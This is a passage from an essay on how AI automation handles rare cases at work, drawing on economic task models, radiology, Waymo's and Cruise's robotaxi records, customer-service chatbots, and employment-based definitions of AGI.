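A solver who supports machines earns n × (z − z_AI), where z is now her own knowledge and z_AI is the machines' knowledge. She earns only from the problems she can solve and they can't. In one of Ide and Talamàs's examples, h is 0.5 and the machines solve 85% of problems, so a solver supports about 13 machines. If she can solve everything, she earns 13.3 × 0.15, or 2 units, where a unit is the value of one solved problem. In another example the machines solve only 42.5%, and she still earns 2 units. Her earnings are the same because better machines require her help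 less often, so she can support more of them.

On this model, a system that is strong on common cases and weak on rare ones is extremely useful if experts can handle the exceptions quickly. But the model leaves out some of the difficulties that worried Wentworth. It assumes that a worker who can't solve a problem produces nothing but does no harm. In practice, a bank that makes a bad loan loses far more than the profit on a good one, so it may also have to pay for monitoring.

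The model also ranks everyone on one scale, so a solver can do everything her workers can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and allows people and machines to each solve problems that the other can't. A machine may then escalate a problem that any loan officer could easily solve, so handling the exception costs little. It may also escalate a problem that no available person can solve. People can't simply send each problem to whoever is best at it, because they often can't tell who that is until someone has tried.

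### O-ring production and weak links

The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model is named after a seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. As *The O-Ring Theory of DevOps* (2015) summarises it, a product requires several tasks, bad work on any of them lowers the value of the whole, and quantity can't replace quality. For example, two mediocre chefs can't replace one great one. The quality of a task is the average share of the product's maximum value that remains after someone has done it. Multiplying the qualities of all the tasks gives the share that remains at the end.

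A product that takes twenty tasks keeps 12% of its value if each task is done with a quality of 0.9, and 82% if each is done with a quality of 0.99, just as with the loan files. Quality is an average that includes rare failures, so a system that does a task perfectly in 99 cases out of 100 and ruins the product in the other one has a quality of 0.99.

Fixing a weak task becomes more valuable as the other tasks improve. Suppose one task has a quality of 0.5 and a better system would raise it to 1. If the other tasks together preserve 20% of the product's full value, the improvement raises that value from 10% to 20%, but if they preserve 80%, it rises from 40% to 80%. So the better machines get at ordinary work, the more a firm should be willing to pay for a person or system that can handle the rest.

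Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker with a fixed amount of time. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains the model step by step. The quality of each task that the worker does is proportional to the time she spends on it. When the firm automates k of her n tasks, she divides the same hours among those that remain. If the machine does each automated task r times as well as she did, the value of her output is multiplied by:

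r^k × (n / (n − k))^(n − k)

For a job with ten tasks, nine of them automated, this is r^9 × 10. Output rises as long as r is above about 0.77. The machine can be noticeably worse than the worker at nine tasks and still help, because she can spend all her time on the tenth. Partial automation can raise her pay through this effect, which Gans and Goldfarb call the *focus* mechanism.

It relies heavily on quality rising in proportion to time, which can't go on for long. If the loan officer's decisions already achieve 90% of their possible value, unlimited time can improve them by only 11%. Even with that improvement, the value of each loan would fall by almost 90% if nine tasks were done 77% as well as before. The focus mechanism is more plausible for work where people are badly short of time, such as legal strategy or difficult diagnoses.

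Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may automate tasks in bundles, even if machines improve gradually, because automating one task changes the benefit of automating another. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives a related reason for sudden change. A firm might not spend $10 million to automate one of a worker's 20 tasks, since it would still have to employ her for the other 19. Once only one task is left, spending the same $10 million would eliminate the whole job. A reader of that essay concluded that workers may become increasingly valuable and then suddenly lose their value.

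In the O-ring formula, doubling the quality of one task always doubles the value of the product. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use a formula in which such gains run out. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), total output Y depends on the output Y_i of each task:

Y = (sum of Y_i^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The number σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and they assume it's below 1. If σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/Y = 1/Y_1 + 1/Y_2 + ... Two tasks with an output of 10 each then give a total of 5. Raising the first task's output to 1,000 gives a total of 9.9, and even infinite output would give only 10. The task that hasn't improved is a *weak link*. If a bank could check documents a hundred times faster but took as long as ever to decide whom to lend to, its lending wouldn't quite double.

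Jones and Tonetti estimate that private businesses in the United States would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no new kinds of task after 1950. The estimate is rough, partly because they used an AI research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated each year. But it suggests that improving machines for tasks they already do is worth much less than building machines that can do new ones. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects large gains for the whole economy only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

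These formulas describe tasks that go into one product, but a loan officer's files are separate products. If the system can't handle the sawmill's file, the teacher's loan is still worth just as much. The bank can give the sawmill's file to a person, or even turn the sawmill away, and keep most of the benefit of automation. The weak-link argument is much stronger when rare situations turn up inside most products, as in Wentworth's mortgages, or when a single failure can do enormous damage, as in driving.

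### Whether people keep their jobs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans asks when this would happen and when there would instead be fewer workers. Amodei's outcome seems natural in the O-ring model, because the last tasks become more valuable and someone still has to do them. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor's general argument from 2015 that automating some steps of a process raises the value of the human steps that remain. In the hierarchy model, though, one person can look after twenty machines, and it's less obvious what the other nineteen will do.

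The models differ less than this suggests, because neither can determine the number of jobs without an assumption about demand. Suppose a bank has 100 loan officers and adopts a system that leaves them 30% of the labour. If the bank makes the same number of loans as before, it needs 30 officers. To keep all 100 busy, it would need about 3.3 times as many applications, assuming officers didn't use the saved time to do each case better. With Amodei's 10%, demand would have to grow tenfold on the same assumption. Demand could grow enough for software or legal advice, which many people want but can't afford, but this seems unlikely for mortgages, since few people would buy more houses because the paperwork was cheaper.

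Ide and Talamàs rule out unemployment in their main model by assuming there is always more work than people and machines can do. In an extension without this assumption, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, while the most knowledgeable people specialise in the problems it can't solve.

Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. Gans describes work by Autor and Neil Thompson on whether automation removes the more expert or the less expert parts of a job. If machines handle the ordinary loan files, the remaining work needs more expertise, so fewer people can do it and their wages may rise. If machines handle the hardest part, more people can do the rest, so employment may rise while wages fall. A system that is strong on common cases and weak on rare ones will usually have the first effect.

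Something like this happened to travel agents. According to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, their employment in the United States has fallen by more than 60% since the dot-com boom, as customers began to book ordinary trips online. The agents who stayed moved towards expensive and complicated trips, which kept them in work. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025, though part of that rise may have come from the worst-paid agents leaving.

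Garicano, who wrote that essay, is nevertheless sceptical that AI will remove most white-collar jobs. He distinguishes weak bundles of tasks, which a firm can separate cheaply, from strong ones, which it can't. A bundle is stronger if nobody can predict which tasks a customer will need. For instance, a customer-service call can begin with a routine question and turn into a delicate one, and constantly switching between AI and people is expensive. Bundles are also stronger if doing one task helps with another, or if someone has to take the blame for the result. An accountant who signs an audit has a strong bundle, while a bookkeeping clerk has a weak one. The US government projects that the number of accountants and auditors will grow by 5% over the decade to 2034, and that the number of bookkeeping clerks will fall by 6%.

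Only the first of these reasons has much to do with rare situations. Under today's laws, even an AI that learned as readily as a person could not be held legally responsible for a bad audit.

Counting tasks can be misleading too, because a single task can have a long tail of rare situations. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* says we should worry more about long-haul truck drivers than about management consultants, because driving is nearly all of a trucker's job, while a consultant has at least seven or eight tasks. But driving is also Wentworth's main example of work where 99% isn't nearly enough. Truckers are probably at fairly low risk until the system can handle the rare situations, and at high risk after that.

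### Radiology

Radiologists, who diagnose illnesses from medical scans, are a famous test of these ideas. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, once compared them to a cartoon coyote that has already run off a cliff but hasn't looked down, to suggest that AI would replace them. *How to AI?*, which quotes the remark, reports that radiologists are now in greater demand and better paid.

The prediction failed even though plenty of software was available. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved over 870 AI tools for radiology, according to *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*. These tools typically recognise routine patterns in images, while doctors handle complicated cases, clinical judgment and talking to patients. *How to AI?* likewise says that AI does well at specific parts of image recognition. A tool that does one of these parts well is still far from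 being able to read any scan a radiologist might receive.

Distribution shift also affects hospitals. Their scanners, patients and practices differ, and image-reading systems have often done worse at hospitals that didn't supply their training data. A radiologist whose hospital has just bought such a system therefore has good reason to check all its readings, which keeps m high.

Suppose a radiologist spends half her time reading scans and half on everything else. A system that read every scan perfectly would save half her time. If it instead passed 10% of scans back to her, and these took three times as long as usual, it would still save 35%. Of the 65% that remained, 50 percentage points would be work other than reading scans, and only 15 would be the unusual scans. But if the risk of rare cases meant she had to check every scan as carefully as before, the system would save no time. In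 this made-up example, the checking that rare cases make necessary reduces the savings more than the time spent on the cases themselves.

Even ordinary scan readings may be hard to separate from the rest of a radiologist's job. Garicano points out that a radiologist who has spoken to the patient and studied the clinical record reads a scan better than one who sees only the image.

*How to AI?* explains the radiologists' success with the O-ring model, in which doing one task better makes the others more valuable. This may be right, but higher employment and pay are weak evidence for it. If doctors ordered many more scans, demand for radiologists could rise even if a machine could take over some of their tasks without affecting the others. Rules about who must sign a diagnosis would also protect their jobs, however well the software handled rare diseases. Gans recommends comparing how workers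 divide their time, and the quality of the work they still do, before and after they adopt AI. For radiologists, this comparison could show whether their time goes mainly to unusual scans, to checking ordinary ones, or to work that image-reading software was not meant to do.

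## Handling rare cases without human-level adaptability

A hospital can use software to save its radiologists time even if the software can't read every scan. It could buy the same scanner for every ward, or give the software only the kinds of scan that it reads well. Both changes reduce the number of unfamiliar scans the software has to read, without making it better at learning.

### Simplifying the setting or restricting the service

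The economist David Autor pointed out in 2014 that robots install windshields in car factories, but technicians replace broken ones. Robots can do the factory job because every car arrives in the same position with a clean, empty frame. Removing a broken windshield and preparing the old frame took far more adaptability than any robot had at the time.

Autor calls the factory's method *environmental control*. Engineers change the machine's surroundings until odd cases stop occurring. He also describes warehouses where robots carried shelves across a level floor to human pickers, so only the pickers had to recognise and grasp thousands of different products.

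A bank could simplify its setting by taking income figures directly from employers and requiring sellers to settle any dispute over a title before the buyer applies. This works best where one firm controls the setting and handles many similar cases. A factory can decide where each car stops, but a repair shop has to work on whatever its customers bring in. Because a firm may redesign a job to suit the machine, the job can be easier to automate than it seems from how people do it today.

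A firm that can't simplify its setting can still choose which cases to accept. The bank could lend only to salaried people buying ordinary houses and let the sawmill's owners find another lender. Similarly, Uber riders in Austin and Atlanta may get a driverless car from Waymo. According to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*, they get a human driver if no Waymo is nearby.

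Restricting the service works only if the firm can recognise the hard cases before it starts on them. A taxi company knows the passenger's destination in advance, but it may not know that a street on the way has flooded. Someone still has to do the work the firm turns away, so this method can automate most of a job only if easy cases make up most of the work.

### Simulation and specialised systems

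Developers can also prepare a system for rare cases by simulating them. American drivers kill someone about once every 92 million miles, so a test fleet would almost never encounter a fatal crash. Reconstructing a hundred fatal crashes gives developers as many to test on as drivers would produce in about 9 billion miles. Waymo (2023) cites such reconstructions, along with its road mileage, as evidence that its software can prevent deaths. But simulation can't cover events that nobody imagined, and simulated pedestrians may not behave like real ones.

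In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the researcher Eric Drexler proposed a more ambitious workaround, which he called *comprehensive AI services*. He argued that people could develop a growing collection of AI services, each with a limited purpose, such as translating documents or designing circuits. Some of these services would develop new ones. Together, they could come to do any task without anyone building a single general agent.

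When a new kind of work appeared, the development services would collect data, train a new system and test it, so none of the existing services would have to learn the work. The process that produces the systems would be adaptable, but the system that did the work might have very little adaptability itself.

Whether this refutes the necessity claim depends on how efficiently the development process learns. If it could produce a good loan system from a few examples within a week, the whole collection would be roughly as adaptable as a person, and the necessity claim could still be true of the collection. If it needed years and millions of examples, but most paid work was common enough to justify that effort, the claim would be false.

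In *Myth* (2026), RethinkX, a research group that forecasts technological disruption, defends a simpler version of the idea. It argues that a collection of narrow systems can take over labour without AGI, because employers only need machines to do specific tasks. Its examples of narrow systems include chess programs and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. RethinkX adds that people could operate robots remotely until the software improved.

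These examples show that a narrow system can be superhuman at one task, but they don't show that a collection of such systems can do a whole job. In the sawmill case, one service could value the timber and another could check the land title, but something would still have to notice that the cousin can block the felling.

### Recognising a case that needs a person

All of these methods let some unusual cases through, so firms usually also need a way to escalate cases to a person. Escalation works only if the system detects the cases it can't handle and the person has enough time and information to take over.

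A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. The models did this fairly well on familiar kinds of question, but their predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds.

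In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem in older systems that sorted images and text. As they made the test data less like the training data, accuracy fell and the confidence estimates got worse too. Today's models may well be better at this. But if the pattern persists, a system's warnings will be least reliable on unfamiliar cases, which most need escalation.

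Suppose 10% of loan files are beyond a system, and it escalates nine in ten of those to loan officers, along with 5% of the files it could have handled. The officers then receive 13.5% of all files, which seems manageable, but the system gets another 1% wrong without anyone knowing. At a bank with 10,000 files a year, that is 100 bad decisions. The bank could catch more of them by setting the system to escalate at a lower level of uncertainty, but the officers would then also receive many more files that the system could have handled.

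A loan file can wait a few days for a person to review it, but a person who has to take over a car at 65 miles an hour has perhaps a second or two to understand what is happening. Developers of driverless cars try to avoid such handovers by making the car stop somewhere safe before it needs help.

### The cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI gets better, checking its work will become the scarce resource. Computing and accumulated data keep reducing the cost of automating a task, but the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. They think this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code found customers first, since a person can check such output in seconds.

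They also expect good checkers to become scarcer. If a system handles all the ordinary loans, junior loan officers get no practice, and in twenty years the bank may have nobody who can judge a loan to a sawmill. Competition also gives firms a reason to use systems without checking them properly, especially when other people bear some of the harm from mistakes.

One remedy is to have a second AI check the first. If each system misses 5% of errors independently, only 0.25% get past both. But systems trained on similar data may miss the same errors. Up to 5% could then still get through, and the bank would place too much trust in work that passed both systems. Catalini and colleagues also warn about such shared errors.

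Their argument is a theoretical model, and it's easy to overstate. A firm can check a sample of cases, or measure the results of thousands together, instead of having a person look at every one. This works well if failures are easy to see and occur soon after the decision, but badly for loans, where a mistake may take years to show up.

### How many miles it takes to prove a car is safe

Driverless cars are probably the best real-world test of all these workarounds. Developers restrict where the cars go, train them on simulated events and employ people to help remotely, and outsiders can count the crashes.

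In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock showed that it takes a lot of driving to compare the safety of driverless cars and human drivers by counting deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly.

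Let R be the death rate per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − R, so the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − R)^n, which is very close to e^(−nR) when R is small. We want n to be large enough that cars as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

e^(−nR) = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives nR = 3.0, so n = 3/R. With R at 1.09 per 100 million, n is about 275 million miles.

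A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. When Kalra and Paddock were writing, Google had 55 test cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them to the public.

Driving 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. With one death, the same standard would require about 435 million miles, and estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion. Developers also keep changing the software, so miles driven with older versions are weaker evidence about the current one. But mileage doesn't have to be the only evidence. Lorenzo Strigini, a safety researcher, points out in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that developers take many precautions before a car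 reaches the road, so it's more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had.

Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule n = 3/R requires only about 4 million miles.

By the same rule, a bank would have to check 3,000 files and find no serious mistakes to show that its loan system makes them in fewer than one file in 1,000.

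### Waymo's mileage and crashes

Waymo began as Google's self-driving project in 2009 and reached its first million miles without a human driver by February 2023. Waymo reports 220.6 million such miles up to March 2026, including more than 80 million in Phoenix. By February 2026 its fleet was driving over four million miles a week. At that rate it would cover RAND's 275 million in about 16 months.

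| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% |

The 94% figure is based on about three serious crashes, compared with the roughly 50 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Three crashes are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is far too large to be luck.

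These are Waymo's own figures, but others can check them against the crash reports that companies must file with the US government. The benchmark accounts for where in each city the cars drive. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues sorted crashes into eleven types in an earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. In the latest figures, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are down 96%, but rear-end injury crashes are down only 48%. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

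A car that is never drunk and always watches the road can be much safer than the average driver, even if it handles strange situations worse than a sober person would. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of American road deaths in the figures that Kalra and Paddock cite, and distraction in 10%. Waymo's crash figures therefore don't show that its software adapts better than people do. They also leave out mistakes that hurt nobody, such as blocking a street.

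### Where Waymo drives and who helps

Waymo operates in 15 American cities, but its service there has limits. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reported in November that passengers still couldn't ride to or from Los Angeles's main airport, although the service area covered 210 square miles before that month's expansion.

Robotaxi services expand to new places fairly slowly, whereas a person who moves to Germany can rent a car and drive it on the first day. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes trials on closed courses followed by phased testing on public roads. When Waymo announced plans for a service in Germany, its first steps were to map the streets and test the cars with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo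 plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

Once the service is running, it needs few people to help with the driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. A car sends the assistants a question when its software has low confidence in what to do, and the software can accept or reject the answer. The assistants don't watch the cars continuously or steer them. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* adds that only a special team in the United States can move a stopped car.

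Seventy remote assistants on duty around the clock work a combined 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's cars were giving about 400,000 rides a week, so each ride took on average less than two minutes of an assistant's time, including time spent waiting for questions. If the cars averaged 25 miles an hour, human drivers would have spent about 160,000 hours a week at the wheel. The assistants worked about 7% as many hours. This excludes engineers and the people who clean, charge and repair the cars and make their maps.

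We can't tell from this how often the cars need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that the senator asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often their remote staff intervened, and that all seven refused to answer.

### Waymo's failures on unusual events

Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed in situations that most drivers would handle easily. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists several. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had passed school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Such a recall is usually a software update. The school district in Austin said violations had continued after an earlier update.

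Escalating to a human didn't always help with school buses either. Senator Markey's office describes a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a bus after its software requested help and a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused a different problem. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm this. With lights out across much of the city, so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road, adding to the congestion. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

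Staffing for the average number of questions fails when the same rare event, such as traffic lights going dark, affects many driverless cars at once. Suppose 70 assistants can each answer one question a minute. If 1,000 cars send questions at the same time, the last one waits about 14 minutes. Human drivers would have handled the dark lights without help.

Problems with floods and roadworks have been harder to fix. In May 2026 Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were driving into flooded streets, and it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles over the problem. That month it also paused freeway rides after cars entered construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to correct this, and later resumed freeway rides.

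On 5 November three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California banned the company's driverless cars from all its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets. The cars in the construction zone hit nothing and nobody was hurt there, but people were working on those roads.

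Any designer would think of school buses, floods and roadworks, unlike the unimagined events that the simulation argument usually concerns. These familiar situations seem to be difficult because each varies so much. Workers can close a lane with cones, trucks, signs or a man waving a flag, for example. Waymo studied its mistakes in May and corrected the software, but similar mistakes still happened six months later. A person who had once driven into a closed lane would probably recognise the next closure, even if it looked different.

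### Cruise and Tesla

Cruise, owned by General Motors, also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. It said in 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, at least twice as many per car as Waymo had in 2026. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

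Pulling over is usually sensible after a crash, but the software misclassified this one, so pulling over injured her further. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Regulators also accused Cruise of withholding information about the crash, so the edge case wasn't the only cause of its troubles. But it shows how a rare failure can harm a company far more than its average performance would suggest.

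Tesla relies mainly on cameras and a network trained with driving data from its customers' cars, and it tries to do without the detailed maps that Waymo uses. If this works, it should make new cities much cheaper to enter. It is hard to tell how well it is working. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that companies other than Waymo don't publish how many driverless miles they drive, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

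Tesla's remote staff can also take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, according to Senator Markey's office. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that federal regulators opened an investigation one day after Tesla launched its Cybercab in Austin. An investigation isn't a finding of fault, but Tesla hasn't published evidence that its approach needs less local preparation for the same level of safety.

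### Fourteen years of work on one job

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software team for about five years, told Patel in October 2025 that each further "nine" of reliability takes about as much work as the last. Going from 99% to 99.9%, for example, takes about as much work as going from 90% to 99%. He thought his team had gained two or three nines while he was there.

Constant work per nine is a more optimistic assumption than the power-law model, in which each further nine takes a hundred times as much data even if a = 1. The work could stay constant if the tail were lighter, so that each nine added about the same number of new kinds of case, or if developers' tools improved quickly enough to make up for the growing number of cases.

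Waymo is a serious problem for Patel's claim that a predefined set of skills can't automate even a single job. Its cars do nearly all the driving of a taxi driver within their service areas, and they have shown no sign of learning as readily as a person. Waymo's skills were never really predefined, because its engineers keep adding to them, but this means that the engineers supply much of the adaptability and the car needs less of its own. When the engineers solve a problem, they can update thousands of cars at once.

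Waymo took about fourteen years to reach its first million driverless miles and about three more to pass 220 million. The early phase would probably be shorter for the next occupation, since Waymo's project started before modern AI methods and had to wait for better sensors and chips. Waymo has shown that a system without human-level adaptability can do the work, but the four million miles it now drives each week are less than a ten-thousandth of all driving in the United States.

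Driving also suits this approach unusually well because millions of people do it under similar rules. A task specific to one person, such as working on one biologist's slides, would not justify fourteen years of development.

### Customer service

Rare cases ought to be easier to handle in customer service than in driving, because a chatbot can safely transfer a confused customer to a person, and a wrong answer about a refund rarely hurts anyone. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, which suggests that the assistant was solving many of the problems rather than just ending conversations.

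In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the assistant, although many people took the new hiring as proof that the automation had failed. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Klarna seems to have decided that it had too few people for the cases the assistant did not handle, while continuing to automate more of the ordinary ones.

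Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, reversed its decision more completely. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs weren't redundant and let the staff keep them.

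The bank misjudged how much work would be left for people, which is weak evidence about what the bot could do. A bot might handle thousands of calls well while total demand rises or the remaining calls take longer than before.

Customer-service chatbots are also harder to check than driverless taxis. Crashes leave damaged cars and police reports, but a customer who gives up after a wrong answer can look the same in a company's figures as one who got help.

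## Tests that define general intelligence by paid work

Commonwealth Bank misjudged how much work its voice bot had taken over, even though it could count its own calls. People who define general intelligence by paid work need to measure automation on a much larger scale. They have to decide which work counts, how well a machine must do it, and who judges the result. They should also say whether the machine may be trained beforehand or must learn the job as a new employee would, but most don't.

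### Three tests of the ability to work

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an *employment test* in 2005. He wanted it to replace the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his suggestion to measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably.

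Nilsson later relaxed the test, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *What is AGI?* (2013). Machines would only need to be able to automate a job, whether or not any employer used them. He made the change partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as buggy-whip manufacturing did.

MIRI suggests listing economically important jobs and setting an exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial truck licence. No one person could pass them all, but many unusually skilled people could perhaps pass nearly all of them given a lifetime to train for each. MIRI presumes that a general AI could train itself much faster.

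The exams wouldn't check adaptability, because an exam measures what a candidate can do at the time. A system could pass every exam after thousands of years of simulated practice, and then never learn anything again. Nilsson wanted systems to be adaptable, and in the same article he argued for educable systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, instead of a special-purpose system for each job.

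Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, suggested a narrower test in 2023. An AI starts with $100,000 and passes if it makes $1 million on an online retail site within a few months. It would have to find out what sells, design a product, negotiate with a manufacturer and respond to customers. People could help with a few formalities, such as opening a bank account.

The AI would need to cope when a supplier was late or a rival copied its product, so a little adaptability would help. But it could already have had an enormous amount of training in online retail. A single success could also be luck. If a thousand systems each had a 1% chance of succeeding by luck, about ten would pass. And if thousands of copies of a good system opened similar shops, they could compete away one another's profits and all fail, even though none had become less capable.

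In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes the test most like hiring someone. In his *Turing-AGI test*, the candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A human judge designs several days of work without revealing it in advance. For instance, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and give it feedback while it works. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

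Ng wants the work kept secret because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any published test. He would also be happy to see every current system fail, since this would reduce the hype around AGI and the risk of an investment bubble.

One job is a small sample, but a few more would be enough to learn something useful. If the judge drew remote jobs at random, a system that could do only half of them would pass five in a row about 3% of the time, so five straight passes would be decent evidence that a system could do most remote jobs. Showing with 95% confidence that it could do at least 90% of them would take 29 straight passes.

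How much the candidate has to learn depends on which job the judge picks. For customer service, a model that has already trained on millions of customer calls might need to learn only the company's refund policy. If the judge picked the work of Patel's biologist, the model would have to learn to recognise macrophages on one laboratory's slides from a few examples. In either case, a model could perhaps keep several days of instructions in its context or notes, so the test wouldn't show whether it could build on months of experience.

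### The contracts between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a large amount of money depended on the definition of AGI. In 2019 OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) covers this arrangement. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for such a contract. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete one the year before. Under that definition, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

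A system could meet this standard without learning anything, or even being very general. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. A sufficiently popular chatbot could presumably do the same. A machine that learned exactly as people do could still fail to meet the standard because it cost too much to run.

In October 2025, the companies changed the process so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Less would now depend on the verdict, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 whether or not the panel verified AGI, and those rights would include models developed after AGI. But its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.

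The clause seems to have ended six months later. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the clause was gone.

At the launch of Astra in September, someone asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whether the company was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. He replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler takes this to mean that AGI has become a marketing term.

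### Definitions used in forecasting

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, uses two definitions. *High-level machine intelligence* exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* is possible when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions can be met even if no employer adopts the machines. Both exclude anything where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

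The median dates of 2047 and 2116 come from AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The researchers also gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, as Aguilera Briones notes, and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037. The median dates in the 2022 survey were 2060 and 2164, so in one year the forecast moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations.

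AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to one of the two questions, so the 69-year gap probably isn't due to who answered. The questions' wording and context are more likely causes. Researchers asked about full automation first had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and for an occupation they expected to be among the last. Picturing a surgeon at work may have made them think of more things that could go wrong than the words "every task" would, which would partly explain their later date.

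Full automation of labour doesn't require adaptability, since engineers could build a different machine for each occupation. High-level machine intelligence is harder to classify because "every task" in its definition could mean every kind of task that workers do now, or could include learning an unfamiliar procedure, which workers are also paid to do.

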